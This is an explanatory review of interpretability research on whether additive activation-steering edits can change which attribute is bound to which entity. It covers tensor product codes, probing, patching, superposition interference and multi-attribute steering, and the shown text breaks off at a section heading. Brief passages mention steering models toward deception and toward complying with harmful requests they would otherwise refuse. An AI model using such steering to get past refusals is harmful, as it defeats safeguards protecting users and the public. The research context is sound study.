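# Can additive linear edits control bound relational structure in language models?

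## What an additive edit is and what it means for attributes to be bound to entities

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. Almost all current models are transformers, which split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass every token through a stack of layers. Activation steering changes what such a model writes, without retraining it, by adding a vector (a long list of numbers) to its internal state while it runs. Researchers have used steering to change models' helpfulness, style and readiness to refuse requests, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

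Refusal and style are properties of a whole reply, but an edit may instead target a fact about one entity in a text that mentions several, such as Alice's city when the text also gives Bob's. Whether adding vectors can change Alice's city without changing Bob's depends on how the model represents which attributes belong to which entity.

### Activations, directions and steering vectors

At every layer a transformer holds one vector per token, the activation. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues studied in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), has 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers each, so a text of ten tokens gives rise to 640 of them. Each layer takes the activation it receives and adds two things to it:

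new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's activation separately. Each layer only adds to the activation, so the activation is a running sum, often called the residual stream. Later layers receive a vector that an experimenter adds to this sum much as if an earlier layer had added it. In the language models discussed here, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's activation can contain information about the tokens before it but not the tokens after it.

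The usual explanation for why additive edits work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The dot product of the activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction makes it more present. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept works this way, is probably false; Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. (Models also seem to use more directions than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition.) But many concepts do have usable directions, and additive edits rely on them.

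*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the common way to find a direction. The method records activations at some layer and token position for one set of prompts that express the concept and another set that do not, then takes the difference between the two means.

v = mean(h, with the concept) − mean(h, without it)

Here h is the activation and v the steering vector. If the prompts come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same v. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the favourable case, in which the two sets of activations form distinct clusters and the average difference is close to the difference in any single pair. If a "Paris" vector comes from hundreds of sentences in which different people live in Paris, the details about the residents largely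 cancel out and the city remains. The vector is therefore reusable, but it carries no information about which person lives in Paris.

The plain additive edit is then

h ← h + αv

with α setting the strength. To exchange one concept for another, the experimenter takes one vector out and puts another in:

h ← h + α(v_Rome − v_Paris)

This subtract-and-add edit is still a single addition, because it adds the difference between two vectors. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, used edits of this form to replace one character trait with another. The edit removes a fixed, average amount of "Paris", regardless of how much the activation contains. If the activation contained none, the edit leaves a negative amount.

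### Every token, or one entity's tokens

The formulas don't specify which tokens receive the vector. The simplest choice is to add it to all of them. For speech recognition, *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) describes adding the same vector to each frame of an utterance, with at most one vector per layer, to shift the system between groups of speakers. That seems reasonable because a way of speaking is present throughout the utterance.

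An additive edit can instead be applied only at chosen tokens. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) studies questions about the relative position of two objects, where one is the target (the thing to locate) and the other is the reference. The experiment estimates a role direction by contrasting the same object's activations when it is the target and when it is the reference. Because the object stays the same, the contrast isolates its role. The edit then subtracts this direction at the target's tokens and adds it at the reference's tokens, at a single layer. The edit was meant to be destructive, and the disruption depended on its strength.

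The difference is easy to see on a small text, a simplified version of one from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*:

*Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London.*

Suppose we want to change Alice's city from Paris to Rome. Applying the edit at every token works as intended at "Paris". At "London", however, it subtracts a Paris component that isn't there and adds Rome alongside London, leaving Bob with two candidate cities. Editing only at "Paris" avoids this, but it can still affect Bob because his tokens come later and attention can carry the change to them.

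### Binding, and the bag of concepts

Binding is the model's record of which attribute or role belongs to which entity. Swap the cities in the example and the text becomes "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris." Every word is still there, and so is every concept; only the binding has changed. A representation that records which concepts are present, and nothing about how they relate, is a bag of concepts, and it is identical for the two texts. In vectors:

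Alice + Paris + Bob + London = Alice + London + Bob + Paris

No additive edit can repair this. Replacing Paris with Rome in the sum gives a bag in which somebody lives in Rome, but no added vector can specify that it is Alice, because the sum cannot represent who lives where. This loss matters for more than addresses. Dawlah and colleagues point out that a model planning to deceive its user and a user planning to deceive the model involve the same set of concepts.

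The binding problem comes from neuroscience, where it includes the question of how the brain joins colour, shape and texture into one seen object. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related point against neural networks as models of the mind. In a classical symbol system, the expression "A&B" literally contains "A" as a part, and a rule can extract it by its form. In the networks they discussed, one node stands for "A&B" and another for "A", and the only link between them is that activity in one causes activity in the other. The "A&B" node doesn't contain "A", even though its label does. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber give the example of a network that represents a scene by switching on "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", which leaves no way to tell which fruit is red. This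 is called the "superposition catastrophe", using "superposition" in its older sense of patterns that blur when a network overlays them. Wattenberg and Viégas applied the argument to current interpretability research in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). They observed that researchers had become good at finding feature vectors, but that a list of features must be incomplete, because a plain sum of them cannot distinguish a duck perched on a capybara from a capybara perched on a duck.

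Language models do of course answer "Where does Bob live?" correctly, so they must keep bindings somewhere.

### Two places to keep a binding

One option is to store each pair in its own place, which Greff and colleagues call a slot. In a transformer, each token's activation is such a slot. The activation at "Paris" can hold the city together with a mark that ties it to Alice, and the activation at "London" can do the same for Bob. Feng and Steinhardt found marks of roughly this kind, which they call binding IDs. This case is convenient for editing because the location already identifies the entity. A general Rome-minus-Paris vector, which carries no information about Alice, may therefore be enough when added at the right token.

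The other option is to keep several pairs in one activation, say at the final full stop. Location then selects nobody, and the code itself has to keep the pairs apart. Tensor products, which multiply each attribute's vector by a vector for its role, are the classic proposal. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a simpler one. Let x be what a token holds about its own entity and y what it has received about the previous one, and store

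r = x + Ay

where A is a fixed matrix that rotates y out of the way. If v is the direction for Paris as the current entity's city, then Av is the direction for Paris as the previous entity's city, and for a typical rotation in a space of thousands of dimensions the two are almost perpendicular. An editor who subtracts v from such an activation leaves Av nearly untouched. Moving Alice now takes a vector specific to the role, closer to "the previous person's city is Paris" than to "Paris".

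Real models may use both. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B represents a character's trait on that character's own tokens and again, along largely unrelated directions, on the next character's tokens. Overwriting one representation may therefore leave the other intact, particularly if the edit is made at a layer after the copying. How much that matters depends on which representation the model uses.

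### What a model holds and what it uses

Researchers look for such records with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies an activation by learned weights, adds a constant, and predicts a label from the result. To test whether the activation at "London", Bob's city, also carries Alice's city, researchers would collect many texts of the same form, record the activation at Bob's city in each, and train the probe to predict Alice's city. If the probe succeeds on texts not used in training, the activation at Bob's city contains information about Alice's.

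It does not follow that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer reading it, or the probe may have latched on to something that merely goes along with the label. Barez and colleagues call this the probe causality problem. One remedy, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction w from the activation,

h ← h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether the model gets worse at the task. If it does, the removed information probably mattered (erasure is imperfect and can damage neighbouring concepts too). If it doesn't, little follows, since the model may have a second copy.

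Activation patching is the more direct test. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on the target text and on a source text with other people and places. They replace the target's activations at one token, across all layers, with those from the source, and then ask the model about each person. In a version of the example with countries, replacing the activations at the first person's country changed the answer about that person to the new country and left the answer about the second person unchanged. They also froze the activations at later tokens instead of recomputing them, so that the test measured the effect of the patched activations themselves, not of changes they would cause at later tokens.

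Probing and patching can give different results. Bogdan and Lindsey asked a model whether a list of characters included anyone tall. Patching Alice's tokens from a text in which she was tall moved the answer towards yes. Patching the tokens of Bob, who came next, had virtually no effect, although their probes could read the preceding character's trait from such tokens. But the information about Alice on Bob's tokens did play a part when the question was who came after Alice, so the model uses it for some questions and not for others.

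The same problem affects steering, because a direction that predicts well may steer badly. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a model with one direction for "this word is toxic" and another for "the previous word was toxic". A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, usually a harmless function word, will find the second direction. Subtracting that direction everywhere may have little effect if the model's output depends mostly on the first.

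### What would count as control

Put in terms of the example, an additive edit controls a binding if it meets three conditions:

1. To the question where Alice lives, the model now answers Rome.
2. To the question where Bob lives, it still answers London, and nothing else about either person has changed.
3. A strength-matched control, meaning a vector of the same length in an irrelevant direction added at the same place, neither moves Alice nor disturbs Bob.

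An edit that makes the model answer "Rome" to every question passes the first test but fails the second, because Bob's answer changes too. This change in Bob's answer is spillover. An experiment that tests only the edited entity would miss it, so it cannot show that a binding has changed.

The third condition can overturn a result. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to undo deliberate damage ("lesions") in language models by pushing their activations. Pushes along the lesion's own direction undid the damage 95% of the time, but random pushes of the same size at one layer undid it 91% of the time, so hardly any of the effect came from the direction of the push.

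A random direction is also a fairly lenient control, since most random directions in so large a space have little effect on the model. Dawlah and colleagues therefore add two stricter ones. One repeats the fitting procedure with the role labels shuffled, to detect effects that come from quirks of the fitting texts. The other uses a direction fitted in the same way for an entity that does not appear in the sentence, which in the example could be Carol. If Carol's vector shifts the answers about Alice and Bob as much as Alice's own vector does, the edit was not specific to Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey instead apply each vector with both signs and report the difference between the two effects, so that any damage common to both signs cancels out.

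## Editing one role in a tensor product representation

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, developed the tensor product representation partly as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Most networks of the 1980s kept structure in slots, which Smolensky called registers. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven separate pools of input units, one for each letter in the input, so the pool a letter occupied encoded its position. Smolensky wanted a code in which the letter and its position are both patterns over the same units. The resulting representation is simple enough that one can work out by hand what additive edits achieve in the ideal case.

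### Writing and reading the code

Give each filler a vector and each role a vector. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the first by every number in the second. This is the outer product, written ⊗, and it turns a filler of n numbers and a role of m numbers into an n × m table. To store several pairs, add their tables. With a for the role "Alice's city" and b for "Bob's city",

T = Paris ⊗ a + London ⊗ b

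Unlike the bag of concepts, T depends on who lives where. Exchanging the cities gives a different table, London ⊗ a + Paris ⊗ b.

Reading a filler back out is called unbinding. Suppose the roles are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and their dot product is 0. Multiply T by a:

T a = Paris (a·a) + London (b·a) = Paris × 1 + London × 0 = Paris

Multiplying by b returns London in the same way. For example, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (0.8, −0.6), Paris = (2, 1) and London = (1, 3). T has the rows (2, 1) and (3, −1), and no row, column or number in it belongs to Alice. But the dot products of the rows with a are 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 and 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, which give (2, 1), or Paris.

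Unbinding is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they aren't orthonormal. Each role then has an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other. When the roles are orthonormal, each role vector is its own unbinding vector. With more roles than dimensions, the role vectors can't be linearly independent, and their overlaps cause errors in unbinding.

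### Moving Alice, moving everyone, and swapping

To move Alice to Rome, add (Rome − Paris) ⊗ a. Reading the two roles now gives

Alice: Paris + (Rome − Paris)(a·a) = Rome

Bob: London + (Rome − Paris)(a·b) = London

This role-specific edit works as hoped. With Rome = (0, 2), it changes the rows of T to (0.8, −0.6) and (3.6, −0.2). All four numbers are different, but Bob's city still comes out as exactly (1, 3). Spillover therefore depends little on how much of the activation an edit changes.

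The usual recipe for a steering vector, the difference of means, doesn't necessarily produce this edit. Suppose that Rome is Alice's city in half of the Rome texts and Bob's in the other half, that the Paris texts follow the same pattern, and that the other person's city averages out to the same vector m in both sets. Then

mean(T, with Rome) = ½ (Rome ⊗ a + m ⊗ b) + ½ (m ⊗ a + Rome ⊗ b)

and subtracting the corresponding mean for Paris leaves

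v = ½ (Rome − Paris) ⊗ (a + b)

This is a role-averaged vector, with half of the difference Rome − Paris in each role. Adding it once moves Alice's city vector only halfway from Paris to Rome. Adding it at strength 2 changes Alice's city to Rome, but it also changes the vector in Bob's role to London + Rome − Paris. In the numerical example that is (−1, 4), which doesn't represent anyone's city.

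The model's answer about Bob then depends on how it turns a filler into a word. Suppose it picks the city whose vector has the largest dot product with the filler, and the three city vectors are orthonormal. London and Rome then tie at 1, with Paris at −1. With a weaker edit, at any strength between 1 and 2, Rome beats Paris for Alice while London still beats Rome for Bob, so both answers are correct. An experiment that records only the top answer would count this as control, even though the edit has put as much Rome into Bob's role as into Alice's.

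The experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing texts in which Paris and Rome appear only as Alice's city. The difference of means is then (Rome − Paris) ⊗ a, the role-specific vector.

An additive edit can also swap the two cities. The edit vector is (London − Paris) ⊗ (a − b), which adds London − Paris to Alice's role and subtracts it from Bob's.

These vectors all work only if the current fillers are the ones the experimenter assumed. If Alice lives in Madrid rather than Paris, adding (Rome − Paris) ⊗ a changes her filler to Madrid + Rome − Paris. The swap vector has the same weakness. Swapping the cities twice should restore the original fillers, but adding the vector twice leaves Alice with 2 London − Paris and Bob with 2 Paris − London.

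### Linear, but not additive

There is an operation that exchanges the cities whatever they are. Take the matrix S = a ⊗ b + b ⊗ a and multiply T by it:

T S = (Paris ⊗ a + London ⊗ b)(a ⊗ b + b ⊗ a) = Paris ⊗ b + London ⊗ a

S is a simple linear map that acts only on roles, with no reference to Paris or London. Applying it twice restores the original text. If the code has further roles, S needs an extra term that leaves them unchanged.

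No fixed vector can swap the cities in every text. For the text above, the right vector to add is (London − Paris) ⊗ (a − b). For the text in which Alice lives in London and Bob in Paris, it is the exact negative, (Paris − London) ⊗ (a − b). An experimenter who subtracts each text's representation from that of its swapped version and averages the differences over many texts will therefore get zero if every pair of cities occurs equally often in both orders. The experimenter could infer nothing from that zero about whether the model stores the binding, or whether a linear operation could change it.

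Moving Alice to Rome from an unknown city is a mixed case. It takes two steps:

T ← T − (T a) ⊗ a

T ← T + Rome ⊗ a

The first step removes whatever is in Alice's role, so what it subtracts varies from text to text. It is a projection, like the one in amnesic probing, but for a whole role. The second step adds a fixed vector. "Linear" and "additive" therefore mean different things. If a model's structure is linear, a matrix can read or rearrange the bindings. An additive edit uses only constants, so the information about the current fillers has to come from somewhere else, usually from an experimenter who wrote the text and can compute a new vector for each one.

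### Single squares on an Othello board

The first role-specific edits of this sort in a transformer changed a model's representation of a board game. Othello-GPT is a small transformer, with 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers, that learned to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Here, each square is a role and its state is the filler, and a single activation has to represent the states of all 64 squares.

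*Emergent World Representations* (2022), the study that introduced the model, changed single discs by a more laborious method, adjusting the activation step by step until a non-linear probe gave the desired board. In one example, after an edit at the fifth layer, the probe at the sixth layer again classified the disc as its original colour. The new colour lasted only when the experimenters repeated the edit at later layers.

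*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that one addition per layer is enough. Linear probes had seemed to fail on this model because they told black, white and empty squares apart with only about 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to up to 99.6%. A black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so a single direction for "black" averages over two opposite codes, much as the role-averaged city vector averages over Alice and Bob.

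Their edit adds the probe's direction for one state of one square to the activation at every layer. They tested it on 1,000 positions by comparing the model's top predictions with the full set of legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. Flipping a disc left an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.723 with no edit and 0.12 with the non-linear method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 and 0.11. This scoring would often detect damage to other squares, because a move's legality depends on whole lines of discs, but it misses damage to squares that don't affect which moves are legal in that position.

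The probe has a separate direction for every combination of square and state, so the edit is role-specific by construction. We therefore can't learn from the edit whether "mine" on one square has anything in common with "mine" on another, as it would in a tensor product.

### Fitting the code to trained networks

Standard networks contain no step that multiplies fillers by roles, but they might still learn activations with that structure. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this by fitting the formula

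activation ≈ W T + c

where W is a matrix that squeezes the table T into the size of the activation and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and c until the output is as close as possible to the activations of a frozen network. The researchers supply the role-filler pairs for each text by hand. Under this formula a role-specific edit is still a single vector in the activation space, W applied to (Rome − Paris) ⊗ a, since c cancels. (The rotation code of Wattenberg and Viégas also fits the formula, so the results of the three edits carry over to it.)

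The first tests used small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 20. These networks encode the whole sequence in one vector before producing any output. Zhang and McCoy replaced that vector with the formula's output, and the networks still produced the entire correct sequence 99.97% of the time. On average, the formula captured 94% of the variation in the vectors (R² = 0.94). One of the reversing networks got every test sequence right at an R² of only 0.83, so its output apparently didn't depend on the variation the formula missed.

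Zhang and McCoy then tested sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for three language models, measured at the final full stop. They suggest that the fit may be lower for the language models because training never optimised the full stop to represent the sentence. The remaining quarter to a third of the variation in the language models' activations could follow some other scheme.

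In one test, edits built from the formula did at least as well as edits built from the differences between real pairs of sentences. The test started with the vector for a sentence such as "the doctor will see the patient", added the predicted difference between "lawyer" and "doctor" as subject, and ranked every possible sentence of the template by its similarity to the result. A sentence with the right subject but the wrong verb or object counted as a miss, so the test also checked the other fillers. However, it tested only the geometry of the vectors, since no model had to use the edited vector.

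The behavioural test was activation patching. The model is given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and should continue with "actor". Ordinary patching takes the replacement activation from a run in which the first sentence is about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead built the replacement using a computed difference, W applied to (linguist − actor) ⊗ subject. They did this at every layer and at 14 token positions, and measured how far each method moved the model towards "linguist". The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.9998 on OLMo-2-13B and above 0.9999 on the other two language models.

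That is a very close match, but the score covers only the subject. Zhang and McCoy didn't ask the edited model what the linguist did or to whom, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the edit preserved the verb and the object. Patching also worked at positions where success doesn't require the model to keep several fillers apart in one activation. In early layers, the effective position was the subject's own token, where the edit amounts to changing one word. In late layers, it was the last token, where the model is about to write the subject and the edit may just change the next word.

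The fixed template is also a limitation because the subject is always the second word, so a good fit can't show whether the model uses the role "subject" or the role "second word". An edit that assumes one role would fail on a sentence with a different structure if the model used the other.

### Edits that the whole output can check

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, used the same kind of fit on more varied texts and compared several choices of role. In all seven language models examined, roles that count a word's position from both ends fitted activations at the full stop after complex sentences much better than grammatical roles did. Editing "the subject" in such an activation may therefore require specifying its position in the sentence. Giving every word the same role, which reduces the code to a bag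 of concepts, fitted poorly. It did much better on small networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Networks seem to store bindings to the extent that their task requires them.

McCoy and colleagues also edited the full-stop activations of two-clause sentences to replace one noun with another. They trained a separate decoder to write out the preceding sentence from that one activation, and it was nearly as accurate on edited activations as on unedited ones. The decoder outputs the complete sentence, so damage to the other nouns would have been visible. The experiment doesn't show whether the language model itself ever uses the full-stop activation as the decoder does.

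Their edits to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, address that directly, because the model itself produces the output. It solved small problems in arithmetic, logic, Python and English grammar while the researchers subtracted some role-filler pairs from its activations and added others. They ran 31 kinds of edit with 100 trials each, and on average the model responded as if it had read the altered text in 90.3% of trials. Some of the results:

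| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |

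Swapping two numbers is the swap edit from the theory, with a vector the researchers computed for the particular numbers in each expression. In the grammar tasks, the model has to write a whole sentence, so an edit that moved the adjective but garbled something else would count as a failure. The grammar results are therefore much stronger evidence than the patching scores about the second condition for control, that everything else stays the same.

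However, the edit is much larger than a single vector. McCoy and colleagues assumed that each token's activation describes that token and all the earlier ones. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", they therefore edited the activations at "spy" and every later token, in all 25 layers they fitted. They used a different role vector at each token because the role records both where the word belongs and which token holds the copy. When they edited only the tokens being changed, changing fillers worked almost as well, but changing roles became substantially less accurate. So in GPT-OSS, a word's identity is mostly stored at its own token, while information about its place in the structure is spread over the tokens that follow. An edit that misses those later copies leaves the old structure partly in place.

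One check on the grammar tasks is close to a strength-matched control. Moving "popular" from the tutor to the librarian shifts its word position by the same amount in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but changes its grammatical role differently. If only word position mattered, the edit vectors for the two sentences would be interchangeable. Edits with the matching vector succeeded in at least 94% of cases. Edits with the other sentence's vector usually succeeded in less than 10%, though the rate reached 61% for one kind of edit involving relative clauses. This suggests that the vectors are mostly specific to grammatical roles, with some influence from word position.

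Subtracting one pair and adding another would work just as well if the model didn't multiply fillers by roles but had an unrelated vector for each pair, such as one for "Paris as Alice's city" and another for "Paris as Bob's city". The difference matters for pairs that are missing from the researchers' data. With a true product code, they can learn the vector for Rome from texts about Bob, learn Alice's role from texts about other cities, and multiply the two to get "Rome as Alice's city". They can't construct the missing pair this way if the vectors are unrelated.

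To tell the two apart, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs from the fit and then tested it on texts that contained them. For nearly every network, accuracy was well above that of placing the unfamiliar words at random. This result depended on a penalty that favours fits with few dimensions. On texts with five withheld pairs, the penalty raised accuracy in three language models from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. The formula can evidently memorise a vector for each pair, so a high R² alone is weak evidence for a product code. Zhang and McCoy ran the same kind of test on their embedding models, and R² on unseen pairs was still 0.95. They did not run it on their language models. For GPT-OSS, the fits to the logic, code and grammar tasks generalised to unseen pairs, but the fit to arithmetic did not.

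## Interference when several edits share one activation space

The role-specific edit left Bob's city exactly as it was because the role vectors for Alice and Bob were perpendicular. But an activation space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when a model stores more features than that, in superposition, their directions must overlap slightly. Reading any one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Superposition still works as long as only a few of the features are active at a time.

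### How far an edit spills over

Let u be a direction of length 1 along which some later part of the model reads a feature, so that u·h is the strength of the feature in activation h. After an edit of size α along another unit vector v, the readout is

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

The readout moves by α times the overlap between the two directions. The shift doesn't depend on h, so an experimenter who knows both directions can calculate it in advance.

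Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average overlap of zero, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1/√d. At a width of 4,096, which is common for mid-sized models, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose a feature has strength 1 when present. An edit with α = 1 then moves a typical unrelated readout by 0.016, which hardly matters. An edit with α = 10 moves it by 0.16, and one with α = 64 moves it by 1, as much as adding or deleting a whole feature. But among 100,000 random directions, the one closest to v or −v has an overlap with v of about 0.07 in magnitude, so an edit with α = 10 moves that readout by 0.7.

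Suppose that fifty features are active at once, each with strength 1. The readout of any one of them also picks up 49 overlaps of about 1/64 each. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the typical error is √49/64 = 7/64, or about 0.11. If they all had the same sign, the error would be 49/64, or about 0.77, nearly as large as the feature itself. The same arithmetic applies to fifty simultaneous edits. Random directions are therefore fairly safe at moderate strengths, and the serious risk comes from overlaps that are large or consistently share the same sign.

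In a tensor product code, the overlap that matters most for binding is the one between roles. If the model reads Bob's role with the vector b, without correcting for overlap, then adding α(Rome − Paris) ⊗ a changes Bob's filler by

α(a·b)(Rome − Paris)

With a·b = 0.2, Bob moves a fifth as far towards Rome as Alice does, however distinct the cities' own vectors are. (With a role-averaged edit, he moves as far as she does.)

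### Learned features can overlap more than random ones

Early toy models of superposition used features that were rare and mostly unrelated, and training pushed their directions apart. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used real text instead. They recorded which of 10,000 vocabulary words appeared in each passage, then trained small networks to compress that list into a much shorter vector and reconstruct it. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping directions. For example, "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", which usually improves the reconstruction. With only 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when training penalised large weights, as is common in language model training.

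This kind of interference helps only while features occur in their usual combinations, and an edit deliberately creates an unusual one. Adding "December" to an activation raises the readout of "Christmas" whether or not the text is about winter. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural interference, which reflects structure in the data, from incidental interference. Subtracting "Paris" and adding "Rome" avoids some of the structural interference because whatever the two have in common cancels out. The remainder may still weaken "France" and strengthen "Italy", which is desirable for information about Alice but not for unrelated information about France in the same activation.

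Real steering vectors can overlap substantially. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured the overlaps between vectors for five conversational tones in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B. The overlap was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Both are about 25 times the typical magnitude for random vectors at that model's width. Adding "concise" and "expert" together, each at strength 1, therefore moves each tone's readout by only 0.55, while adding "casual" and "empathetic" moves each by 1.46.

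### Effects of normalisation and attention

The calculation so far assumes that later layers read the activation linearly, but each layer of a typical transformer first rescales it to a standard size. Suppose v is perpendicular to h. The edit lengthens the activation from ‖h‖ to √(‖h‖² + α²), and the rescaling then shrinks everything that was already there by the factor

‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + α²)

An edit half as long as the activation weakens every existing feature by 11%, and one of equal length weakens them by 29%, even if the edit overlaps with none of them.

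Attention is even more sensitive. The model weights each earlier token by computing a score for each one, exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. Suppose that, when the question is about Bob, 80% of the attention in some component goes to "London", 10% to "Paris" and 10% elsewhere. If an edit at "Paris" raises that token's score by 1, its share grows to 23% and London's falls to 68%. If the score rises by 3, "Paris" gets 69% and "London" 28%. Bob's answer may then change even though nothing at his own token has changed. This is one possible reason why strong steering of one entity could damage another's trait.

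A linear approximation still often works tolerably well near the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) predicted much of a steering vector's effect by passing the vector alone through the final normalisation and output matrix. On three models, the resulting score for the target word had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the measured change in that word's probability.

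### Steering several attributes at once

Most experiments on combining edits concern several attributes of one response, such as caution and brevity. The simplest method adds the edit vectors.

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, replaces the addition with a rotation. For each attribute it takes two directions, the difference of means and the main remaining variation between paired examples, and it merges all of these into one shared subspace. At each token it then checks which attributes the activation points away from. A weighted sum of those attributes' directions, rescaled to length 1, gives a target t. The method splits the activation into a part inside the subspace, h_in, and a part outside it, and changes only the first:

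h_in ← ‖h_in‖ t

Rotation keeps the activation's length the same, so the method can act at every layer, whereas repeated additions build up and make the text less coherent. An optional small addition after the rotation helps when h_in is too short for the rotation to have much effect.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering one, two or three attributes at a time. The attributes were the five tones and five traits, including deception and empathy. They compared ORBIT with plain addition and K-Steering, which follows the gradients of a trained classifier. On pairs of traits in the smallest model, a judge model's average score out of 10 was 1.76 without steering, 1.87 with K-Steering, 2.50 with addition and 4.03 with ORBIT. On a second measure, which is positive only if every targeted attribute improves, ORBIT was positive in all 18 settings,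 while addition was negative for triples of tones on all three models. But ORBIT's margin was sometimes tiny (0.02 in one case), and addition had slightly higher average scores than ORBIT for triples of tones on the two larger models.

The rotation discards h_in's previous direction, much as the two-step edit clears Alice's role before writing in Rome. Both edits require that the part they overwrite contain nothing else the model needs. If the directions for Alice's city and Bob's city lay in the same subspace, the rotation would overwrite both.

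Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, kept the addition but let its strength vary. Each attribute has a fixed direction d at each layer and a gate, a small linear function that computes the strength from the current activation:

h ← h + (w·h + b) d

Training adjusts only w and b. The researchers first trained a gate for each attribute alone, then trained the gates for each combination together, with all the edits active. They tested nine models on 126 pairs, each combining a target language with a behaviour such as formality or refusal. The score is low if the response misses either attribute or stops answering the question.

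| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained jointly | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Plain addition | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

ORBIT's advantage over addition didn't hold for these pairs. Jointly trained gates also preserved more of the models' general knowledge than plain addition did. On two Llama models, average accuracy on four knowledge tests was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint gates and 41.6% with plain addition.

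The gap between separate and joint training is the most informative result for binding, because the directions in each pair were nearly perpendicular and the overlap formula would predict little interference. But a gate trained alone later receives activations that the other edit has altered, and it wasn't trained on those. Joint training on Llama-3.1-8B coordinated the two gates, which were more often strong at the same time and had the same sign only 39% of the time, down from 71%. Some of the gain may instead come from the examples of the desired combination that joint training also provides.

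Plain addition sometimes works. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Steering toward both a target language and compliance with harmful requests beat prompting on all four, although prompting is a weak baseline there because the models often refuse. Steering toward both a language and conciseness generally did worse than prompting. The vectors in the first pair were closer to perpendicular, and Kang and colleagues conjecture that this is why they combined better. Two pairs are weak evidence for this, and the results with gates suggest that small overlap isn't enough for vectors to combine well.

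None of these attributes is tied to a particular entity. A bag of concepts could represent a reply that is both formal and in German. Making Alice formal and Bob casual is different because the same concept has to be strengthened in one role and weakened in the other. Success with several attributes is therefore no evidence that an edit can respect bindings. Two role-specific edits would still be subject to the same sources of interference, since they would also overlap, increase the activation's norm, and change the input to later layers.

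Gates could also help with the swap edit, which must add the vector v = (London − Paris) ⊗ (a − b) for one order of the cities and −v for the other. With orthonormal cities and roles, the gate −(v·T)/2 equals 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so adding v multiplied by the gate swaps the cities in both cases. Gurgurov and colleagues used gates of this form but didn't try them on bindings.

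### Moving a relation held across several tokens

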